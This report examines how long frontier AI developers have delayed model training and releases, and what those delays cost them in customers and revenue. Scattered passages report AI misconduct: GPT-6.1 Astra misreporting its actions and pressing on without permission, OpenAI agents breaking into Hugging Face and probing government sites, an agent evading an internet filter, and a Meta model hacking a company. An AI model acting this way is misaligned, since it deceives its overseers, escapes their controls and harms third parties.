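# What constrains AI developers from delaying model releases: competitive, legal and talent pressures

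## What a delay is and who decides on it

A few companies, known in the field as frontier developers, train the most capable artificial intelligence models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their models are large neural networks that write text and software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision. Most of these companies earn money by selling access to their models, so they can't recover what they spent on a finished model while nobody can buy it. But developers sometimes hold a model back, let only a few outsiders use it, or put off training the next one, usually because they think the model could do damage that they cannot yet prevent. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow its releases. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario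 Amodei, also announced delays.

### From training to release

Work on a new model usually starts with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through a network and gradually adjusts its parameters, or weights, until the network predicts the data well. This takes weeks or months on a very large computing cluster. The resulting base model has learned a great deal from the data but makes a poor assistant.

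In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer can do this more than once from the same base, so a late failure does not necessarily mean starting over. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, which misreported its own actions to users and pressed on with tasks without asking permission. The company still hoped to put the base model through further reinforcement learning, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

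Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Staff measure what the model can do and what it tends to do when nobody is steering it. Outsiders increasingly take part. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements for the evaluation group Apollo Research to examine selected OpenAI models before release and for METR, another evaluation group, to assess the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

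Then the developer's own employees start using the model. OpenAI treats this as a separate stage, preceded by a safety review. During research the model runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. According to the summary of the policy in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, by the Chinese technology site IT之家, employees using the model internally can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Internal use is also valuable because a model that programs well can help to build its successor.

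Developers may give outside users access in two steps. In a restricted release, the developer gives the model only to selected users or withholds some of its capabilities. Anthropic's safety policy web page still includes a 2024 plan for how this selection might work, in which the company would check how trustworthy a partner is and whether its purpose is beneficial, then adjust the safeguards for that partner (Anthropic, 2026). Many models skip this step and go straight to general release, which opens the model to any paying customer or to the public.

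### Four kinds of delay

A developer can delay training, delay internal use, replace a general release with a restricted one, or delay general release and give outsiders nothing in the meantime. These delays have different drawbacks, but news reports often conflate them. On 30 November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He also mentioned a pause in the general release of some newer models and a limit on employees' use of another. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to the public release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguished the paused release from the later training start.

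In an invented example, a developer starts pretraining a model on 1 January, its staff can use the model from 1 July, and customers can buy it from 1 September. General release brings in an extra $1 billion a month in sales, while release only to selected customers brings in $200 million. With the model's help, the research staff do in four weeks what used to take them five. One of these steps is then delayed by two months.

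| What slips | Staff get the model | Customers get the model | Sales lost by 1 November | Research lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 September | 1 November | $2 billion | about two weeks' work |
| Internal use only | 1 September | 1 September | none | about two weeks' work |
| General release, with a restricted release meanwhile | 1 July | selected customers 1 September, everyone 1 November | $1.6 billion | none |
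| General release, with nothing meanwhile | 1 July | 1 November | $2 billion | none |

The sales column is a very rough estimate. The true loss could be smaller, because some customers who cannot buy in September will buy in November, or larger, because others will have gone to a rival by then and will stay there. Delaying internal use may also delay general release, if the developer relies on its employees to find faults before it sells the model. The company then loses both research time and revenue.

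The research column probably understates how much a training delay sets back research, because it counts only the help that the finished model would have given. Researchers also learn from the training run itself. When OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning in August 2026 to raise its safety standards, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said of the pause, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Researchers can recover some of that time by working on other projects.

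On the other hand, a training delay doesn't reduce sales until later. In the example, nobody outside the company would notice anything before September, because the older models stay on sale. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic, which released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's announcement. It also points out that only Anthropic knew the original November date, and only Anthropic will know when pretraining starts. I don't think this means the delay was imaginary, and neither does the post. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But outsiders have to rely on the developer to tell them how long a training delay lasts.

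The starting date of a release delay is also uncertain because a delay begins when the developer could have sold the model, and companies and their critics can disagree about when a model was fit for sale. Thezvi reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a normal business decision, saying the model would not have been good for users. On that view, OpenAI rejected a poor product and gave up less revenue than it would have by holding back a good model for safety reasons.

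### What the time is for

Developers spend some of the delay finding out what the model can do. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the highest risk level for cyberattacks in its policy. It promised to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

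Developers may also delay a release because its safeguards are not ready. These commonly include classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic paused its general releases in the autumn because it judged its classifiers too weak for more capable models. A developer can keep using a model internally during this kind of delay, since the concern is how people outside the company would use it.

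Delaying a release does little to protect a model's weights from theft, because the weights exist from the moment training begins. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's classifiers. A developer that doubts its security therefore has reason to delay training itself. Anthropic gave protection against theft as one purpose of its delay to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists the work: highly restricted computing clusters, more than 100 additional employees moved to safety projects, and changes to the training data and reinforcement learning tasks meant to improve alignment, the degree to which a model acts as people intend. Delaying training also leaves time to change the pretraining data, which has to be done before pretraining.

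A delay can also give outsiders time to repair their own systems. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful to both attackers and the software's owners, and a restricted release gives owners access first. The amount of repair work may be large. Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a scale Amodei considered representative of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. The developer can assign more engineers to its own classifiers, but it has little control over how long outside repairs take because it cannot make a hospital or a water company install a patch.

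### Safety frameworks and the people who sign

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, and at what stage. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys such a model, so a High rating can delay a release. A model has "Critical" capability if it could open up new routes to severe harm. Safeguards must then also be in place during development, so a Critical rating can delay training. In cybersecurity, a model that could attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance would count as Critical. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds it first set in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To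 Rewrite Preparedness Framework*.

Anthropic relies less on fixed triggers. Under the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It also sets public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

Executives normally decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards suffice and makes a recommendation, but management decides (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). By November 2026, OpenAI was also describing oversight by a safety committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out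 the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must approve a risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same dangers anyway.

These frameworks are largely voluntary, and the companies that follow them also write them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, so an executive determined to release a model could seek a change in the rules. The frameworks also seldom stop a chief executive from delaying a release. Anthropic made explicit in April 2026 that it may pause development whenever it thinks fit, whether or not the policy requires it.

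### The developers, and how long they might wait

Owners and investors have more to do with it, and the main developers differ in who these are. As of December 2026:

- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is private and expects to list its shares in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).
- Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026; Amazon owns nearly 15% of it and Google around 13%, by the filings cited in Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.
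- Google, the maker of Gemini, belongs to the listed group Alphabet.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and maker of the Muse models, is itself listed.
- xAI, the maker of Grok, is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) notes.

Whether a delay is long depends on the developer's lead, meaning the time a rival would need to match its best model. Amodei called six weeks substantial for this reason. In the essay that Mathur summarises, he argued that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. A wait of several months could use up all of it, and a year could also use up the American lead over China. The question is whether a leading developer could still wait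 weeks, months, or a year or more, and how much the answer changes if its rivals agree, or are required, to wait too.

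## How long developers have held models back

Past delays have ranged from two weeks to 22 months. They are hard to compare because developers spend some of the time between training and sale on ordinary work, such as testing the model and building a product around it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gives a rough idea of how long the ordinary work between training and release can take. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained it nine to 12 months earlier, so between January and April 2024. The first version went on sale in June 2024, two to five months after training, with no announced delay. A developer that reports holding a model for four months may therefore have needed some of that time anyway.

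### The long waits of 2019 to 2023

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version about a twelfth of the size. It explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, just under nine months after the announcement.

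OpenAI used the time to let outside researchers study the smaller versions. Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found the model's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for the version released in May. OpenAI also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay was doing little to limit access, since two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy of the full-sized model in August.

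Google waited much longer with LaMDA, a model built for conversation. It demonstrated the model in May 2021 and from August 2022 let the public try a few narrow tasks with it in an app. Managers worried about giving false or offensive answers to people who trusted Google for facts. In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. In March 2023, 22 months after the demonstration, Google opened Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA, to users in the United States and Britain. ChatGPT already led the market by then.

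Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and also kept it off the market. Its unusual reason was to avoid speeding up the whole field by showing what such a model could do; it did not claim that the model itself was dangerous. According to *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company used Claude for safety research instead. It put Claude on sale in March 2023, 10 to 12 months after training, once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. By then, ChatGPT had greatly weakened Anthropic's original reason for waiting by showing everyone what a chatbot could do.

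OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. It spent about six of those months making the model safer and better at following instructions, and more than 50 outside experts tried to provoke harmful behaviour. Much of this was ordinary product work, so GPT-4 is the weakest of the early examples of delay. But OpenAI did consider waiting longer, and it asked forecasters how the timing of the release would affect competition between developers. According to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), they predicted that delaying another six months would reduce the pressure on others to hurry, but OpenAI released the model without that delay.

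### Shorter and less certain cases

Clear examples were rarer over the next two years. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but by that November Amodei would say only that it would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. He gave no safety reason, and the article discusses the delay alongside disappointing results across the industry. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a developer is holding a model back because it is dangerous or because it isn't good enough. The next Opus model that customers could buy was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

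Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet over a safety concern but did not announce the delay. Days before the planned launch, in the winter of 2024–25, its safety team worried that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Amodei told staff to take as long as they needed to assess the risk, according to Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, a Swedish article based on Bloomberg's reporting. The model proved less risky than the team had feared, and Anthropic released it in February 2025. The delay was probably short, although Realtid doesn't give its length.

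OpenAI's most visible delay of 2025 was to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The company first moved the release from June to later in the summer. In July, days before the new date, Altman postponed it again for more safety tests, pointing out that a company cannot take back weights once it has published them. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks after the second planned date. A company that sells access to a model can add a classifier or withdraw the model after release, so it has less reason to resolve every safety doubt first.

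### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back its Mythos model for longer than any other developer is known to have held back a finished model in 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could start repairing their systems, and in June it released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

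A fair estimate of the delay is two to four months. Nobody outside Anthropic had general use of the model between February and April, but Anthropic might have needed those two months for any model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet also spent at least about two months between training and sale. The two months from April to June are easier to count as delay, because Anthropic had by then judged the model fit for a restricted release to some customers and was withholding it from the rest.

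Amodei's account came months after the event and in answer to critics, so he had an interest in making the sacrifice sound large. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times circumstances leave it little choice, in ways outsiders may not notice. It is reasonable to apply the same caution to every developer's stated reasons. A company short of computing power, for example, might have to limit access to a large model whether or not the model was dangerous.

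### OpenAI's two pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 followed a serious accident in July, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the company's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July.

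On 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability, it stopped internal work on the model that did not meet its new, stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for customers. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra began to reach selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first restrictions, but OpenAI still limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers.

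The second pause was wider. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then announced a pause in all other training and testing of its most capable models and in any use of them with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Both explanations may be right, since OpenAI had disclosed the probing only hours before.

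This pause was broader than the August one because it also covered internal use. Employees could not give these models tasks that required searching the web or running a program, which is much of what makes such models useful for research. OpenAI promised to resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, but did not commit to a date.

It is unclear when the pause ended, but a comment on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives a loose estimate of its length. The commenter, RogerDearnaley, believed that safety problems had slowed OpenAI in the autumn by about as much as Anthropic's delay, which would be around six weeks. He gave no dates or source, and he may also have been counting the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

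OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but news came on 28 September that it had cancelled the release. KTVU attributes the cancellation to safety concerns among OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour. No outside accident forced the decision, and OpenAI set no new date. If the company retrains the base model and sells the result under another name, the length of the delay will be hard to measure.

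Less is known about a delay at Meta. In September, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model hacked another company during a misconfigured security test. That incident may have prompted the delay, but the only evidence for a link is the order of events. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while arguing that the industry did not need a general slowdown, since companies could make such decisions one model at a time.

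### Anthropic's postponed training run

In its latest delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Amodei states in a paragraph that StanislavKrym reproduces. Press coverage has confused this with a delayed release, even within single articles. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to a release, but the text refers to a training run.

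Moving a start from "November to January" could take up to 13 weeks, from 1 November to 31 January, so "at least six weeks" is towards the lower end of the possible range. Anthropic will also wait longer if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January. However, the delay sets research back by less than its full length. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) cites a footnote in which Amodei explains that smaller-scale research has continued and that he expected it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

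A LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, suggested more sceptically that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and be about to spend its time and computing power on their reinforcement learning, so it would not have been ready to start the next pretraining run much before January anyway. Another commenter replied that faking such a public claim would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. Neither had inside knowledge. But even if Anthropic had a real November date and moved it for the reasons it gave, it could have lost less than six weeks' work because it had another productive use for its computers.

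Amodei also denied that any incident, or any credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the delay as proactive. Nolan reports rumours from the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption. The company did not confirm the rumours, and some experts dismissed them. No good evidence connects them to the delay. If the delay mentioned in Anthropic's October share prospectus is the same one, the company had decided on it well before that weekend.

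The delay Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus is probably the same one Amodei described later. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, said Anthropic had recently decided to put off pretraining a new base model by over a month to better protect its weights against theft. Amodei's description matches this in subject, main reason and approximate length, and Tech Trenches treats the two as a single delay. Some news reports suggest otherwise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes a pause in training before Anthropic continued, which sounds like an episode that had already finished by October. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) describes a delay to pretraining and mentions no restart. If there were two delays, Anthropic put off pretraining by at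 least ten weeks in total during 2026.

For investors, the length of a pause matters less than the developer's admission that it could cost them money. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic has warned that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave the company behind its rivals. A developer can therefore truthfully describe the same six-week pause as a commercial risk in October and as an example to the industry in November.

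Amodei gave no length for the two other delays in the same essay, the pause in general releases and the limit on employees' use of one frontier model. Anthropic set that limit while it continued testing and improved its monitoring, according to the passage Johnson quotes. Rojas lists the Fable and Mythos versions of 9 November as the newest models available to the public, so the release pause either began after that date or applied only to models more capable than those two.

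Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. Safety and security research can start immediately. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days according to Nolan. Anthropic calls its own rule an experiment, and the rule may have no effect for some time because the next frontier model is not yet in training.

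### How the delays compare

| Model | Kind of delay | Stated reason | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | General release, in stages | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Just under 9 months | OpenAI published the full model |
| LaMDA (Google, 2021–23) | General release | False or offensive answers, reputation | 22 months | Bard opened after ChatGPT's success |
| First Claude (Anthropic, 2022–23) | General release | Avoiding a faster race | 10–12 months | On sale in March 2023 |
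| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2022–23) | General release | Testing and safety work | 7 months, much of it ordinary work | On sale in March 2023 |
| Open-weight gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | General release | More safety tests | About 3 weeks after the July date | Published on 5 August |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | General release, with a restricted release from April | Hacking ability | 2–4 months | General release of Fable 5 in June |
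| Latest models, including Astra (OpenAI, August 2026) | Training and some internal use | Stricter controls after the Hugging Face attack | 2 weeks for most of the paused training; largest run held until 28 August | Training resumed; Astra released from 3 September |
| Most capable models (OpenAI, September 2026) | Training and internal use | Agents evading controls | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | General release | Unauthorised behaviour | No new date | Release cancelled |
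| A Muse model (Meta, 2026) | General release | Safety and security | Unclear | Unclear |
| Next frontier model (Anthropic, 2026) | Training | Protecting weights, alignment | At least 6 weeks | Start planned for January 2027 |
| Newer frontier models (Anthropic, autumn 2026) | General release | Weak misuse classifiers | Not given | Unclear |
| One frontier model (Anthropic, 2026) | Internal use | Testing and monitoring | Not given | Unclear |

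Only eight of these 13 delays have a usable length. The four from before April 2023 lasted seven months or more. Of the four since then, the longest, for Mythos, lasted four months or less, and the others lasted between two and about six weeks. The overall median would be about five months, which is not typical of either period.

Delays became shorter after chatbots turned into a business. Google could hold LaMDA back for a year and a half without losing a customer to a better chatbot because nobody was selling one, and Anthropic had no customers to lose in 2022. This does not prove that competition shortened the later delays, because the recent cases also include more training pauses, which seem to be shorter than release delays, and developers now have more practice at testing. But no developer is known to have withheld a finished frontier model from all outside users for even six months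 since ChatGPT's success became obvious.

Calendar time also understates the recent delays. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay in late 2026 gives up about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in late 2025. The conversion is crude because the estimate covers only well-specified tasks at one company, but it still means that a developer today could wait much less time than OpenAI did with GPT-2 and fall just as far behind.

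None of the 13 decisions to delay was conditional on a rival doing the same. Two of them, OpenAI's pauses in August and September, clearly followed incidents in which its models got out of control, and Meta's may have too. Developers made the other decisions because of what they found in their own tests, what they feared a future model might do, or, in the case of the first Claude, the effect on other companies. So developers have sometimes waited without an accident, but no delay of known length that began after 2023 has lasted longer than four months.

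This record leaves out delays that never became public, and some of those it includes became public only by chance or long afterwards. The public learned of the doubts over Claude 3.7 Sonnet from journalists. Anthropic first mentioned its training delay in about 94 pages of risk factors, which it would have had less reason to write if it had not been selling shares. It disclosed the limit on its employees' use of a frontier model in an essay about responsible development, without naming the model.

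Developers have reason to publicise a delay that makes them look responsible and to keep quiet about one that would reveal to rivals how far ahead they are. It is hard to know whether this makes the typical delay on record too long or too short. Waits of a few days may go unnoticed, in which case the true typical delay is shorter than the record suggests. But it could also be longer, because a long wait can stay hidden if the company never announced the model, and several of the unfinished delays will grow before they end. The record is therefore better evidence that a leading developer can wait several weeks than that several weeks is the limit.

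## What a late model costs in customers and revenue

A release delay costs a developer most when a rival releases a better or cheaper model in the meantime. Customers then compare the rival's new model with the developer's old one, and some move part of their work to the rival. Many business customers pay by the amount of text a model processes, so the developer's revenue starts to fall the day they move.

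### How customers move

Suppose an insurer uses Claude to summarise claims. Its software sends each claim to Anthropic through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests between programs. When a rival releases a new model, the insurer's engineers can run a few hundred old claims through both models and compare the summaries, speed and price. If they prefer the new model, they change the web address, access key and model name in their software. Many developers accept requests in the format that OpenAI made common, so the engineers may have little else to rewrite. The programmer Lasn argues in *Anthropic Has No Moat* that a customer can swap one model for another in an afternoon, because the customer's software, instructions and data stay on its own computers.

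Routing services such as OpenRouter and Vercel make switching even easier. They offer many developers' models through one account and interface, so a customer can change models by editing a single setting. Open-weight models processed 13% of the text that passed through Vercel's service in April 2026 and more than half in August, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* describes a similar surge on OpenRouter, where Chinese models took several of the top places as customers tried to save money.

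Anthropic still collected nearly two-thirds of the money spent through Vercel, although its models handled less than half of the text. Customers must therefore have paid at least about twice as much per page for Anthropic's models as for open-weight models. They seem to have given bulk work to the cheap models and kept paying Anthropic for difficult work. Some of the shift may also have come from existing customers giving large new jobs to cheap models, without anyone leaving Anthropic. Vercel's customers chose a service built for switching, so they probably switch more readily than most.

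How quickly a late model reduces a developer's revenue depends on how its customers pay. A company that buys ordinary office software by the year keeps paying until the subscription ends, even if its staff have stopped using the product. But about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, according to The Indian Express. Many of them have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). Five customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue between January and September, so losing one of them would cut revenue by about 5% on average.

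Several things make customers slower to switch suppliers. Some large customers have agreed to spend a minimum amount over one or more years. Instructions tuned for one model may work badly with another, and a bank or hospital may need weeks of security and legal checks before it can send data to a new supplier. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, puts most weight on integration. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had 54% of the business market for AI coding, and customers had built it into the systems they use to test and release software. PitchBook argues that a better model from a rival would not displace it.

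Grandhi (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* that 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers who buy Claude this way have already settled the billing and legal terms, which gives them a reason to stay. But the same marketplaces also sell rivals' models, often through the same account, which makes it easier to switch.

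Lasn is probably right about small, self-contained jobs like the insurer's summaries, and PitchBook is probably right about large programming teams. Customers can also split their work between suppliers. The insurer could keep using Claude for its claims and give all its new work to a rival, in which case Anthropic would keep the customer but miss out on the growth.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark results into one capabilities index. It counted 17 changes at the top of the index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A model held back for three months could therefore miss its whole time at the top. If the count includes developers that overtook their own models, it overstates how often customers had a reason to switch developers. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box,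 described the pattern to Axios from a customer's side as a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging".

The developer in second place is often close behind. Lasn puts rival models about two points below Claude on a coding benchmark, a difference that few customers would notice in their own work. Small gaps like this help a developer that delays a release, since its old model still looks nearly as good as the rival's new one. But they also lead customers to give more weight to price.

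The gaps Amodei gives, a few months between American companies and six to 12 months to Chinese models, are upper limits. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* quotes him as saying they are "rarely more than" that, so a typical lead would be shorter. He had a reason to make leads sound short, since he was defending the size of Anthropic's own delay, but Epoch's count also suggests they are short. PitchBook reports longer-lasting benchmark leads, with a half-life of six to 12 months, which is hard to reconcile with 17 changes in 28 months.

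Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to an Epoch estimate cited by Hürriyet Daily News. That is shorter than the six to 12 months Amodei gives for China, although several of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Both figures could be right if four months is the usual gap and six to 12 months is the largest. The gap also varies by task. Axios reports that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models in two cybersecurity evaluations, though American developers have since released stronger models.

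Because of the four-month gap between closed and open-weight models, a developer that holds back a successor for four months after its current model goes on sale will probably leave customers able to find an open-weight model that is about as capable and may be much cheaper. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

The investment research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in November 2026. At a steady rate, that is a drop of about 14% a month, or more than a third over a three-month delay. A developer with nothing new to sell for three months must therefore lower its prices, or customers will be able to buy the same performance elsewhere for less. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models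 by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

### Revenue from new models

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News and Grandhi's reports on the company's prospectus. Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that it must keep releasing more capable models to attract customers and increase its revenue, according to The Indian Express.

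But a delay would not cost Anthropic 80% of its revenue, because the models behind that figure are already on sale and would stay on sale while the next one waits. Anthropic would also have earned much of that money without them. Existing customers move from the old version of Claude to the new one, usually by changing one word in their software, and their spending then counts as revenue from a new model. Anthropic released at least four versions of Claude Opus alone in 2026. A company that replaces its products this often will earn most of its money from recent ones, even if very few customers would otherwise have left for a rival.

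The loss from a late release depends on what share of customers would switch to a competitor rather than keep using the current model. There is no public estimate of that share, so the example below uses an assumed value.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. At an 80% share, models under six months old brought in about $13.4 billion of that. Suppose Anthropic delays their successors by three months, and customers move 10% of this spending to rivals on the first day and keep it there for the whole three months. Anthropic would lose about $1.3 billion, or 8% of the quarter's revenue. If customers moved 30%, it would lose about $4.0 billion, or 24%. Different assumptions about timing would change these figures considerably.

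| Assumption | 10% of spending moves | 30% of spending moves |
|---|---|---|
| It all moves on the first day and stays away for three months | $1.3 billion | $4.0 billion |
| It moves at an even rate over the three months | $0.7 billion | $2.0 billion |
| It moves on the first day, and revenue would otherwise have grown by 45% | $1.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| It moves on the first day, and half stays away for another three months | $2.0 billion | $6.0 billion |

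The third row is the most relevant to a company growing as fast as Anthropic, because losing a customer also means losing the spending that customer would have added. The fourth adds the cost of customers who don't come back immediately. A customer who has spent a month testing a rival's model and rewriting its instructions has little reason to repeat the work as soon as Anthropic catches up. According to PitchBook, integration makes customers less likely to leave Anthropic, and it would then make these customers less likely to leave the rival.

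These sums are lost revenue, and the lost profit would be somewhat smaller. By Grandhi's figures, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying for the computing that serves its customers. At that rate, $4.0 billion in lost sales would mean about $3.4 billion in lost profit, or more if Anthropic had to pay for the unused computers anyway.

Anthropic could also keep customers by lowering its prices, but this might cost as much as losing some of them. A 20% price cut on the same $13.4 billion would reduce revenue by about $2.7 billion a quarter if usage stayed the same. The loss would probably be smaller, because customers use a model more when it is cheaper.

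### Google's late start

A developer can start very late and still recover, as Google did. Google waited a long time to release LaMDA, which gave OpenAI time to make ChatGPT the product people thought of first. In February 2023, Alphabet's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day after Google made a factual mistake in an advertisement for its own chatbot, Bard.

Google renamed the chatbot Gemini a year later and added its models to its search engine, phones and office software. In October 2025 it reported 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app. That December, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026), a commentary illustrated with the chief executives of Anthropic and Google, describes OpenAI as the company in a trap. This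 is one commentator's opinion, and ChatGPT still had more users than Gemini at the end of 2025, but Google's late start clearly did not keep it out of the market.

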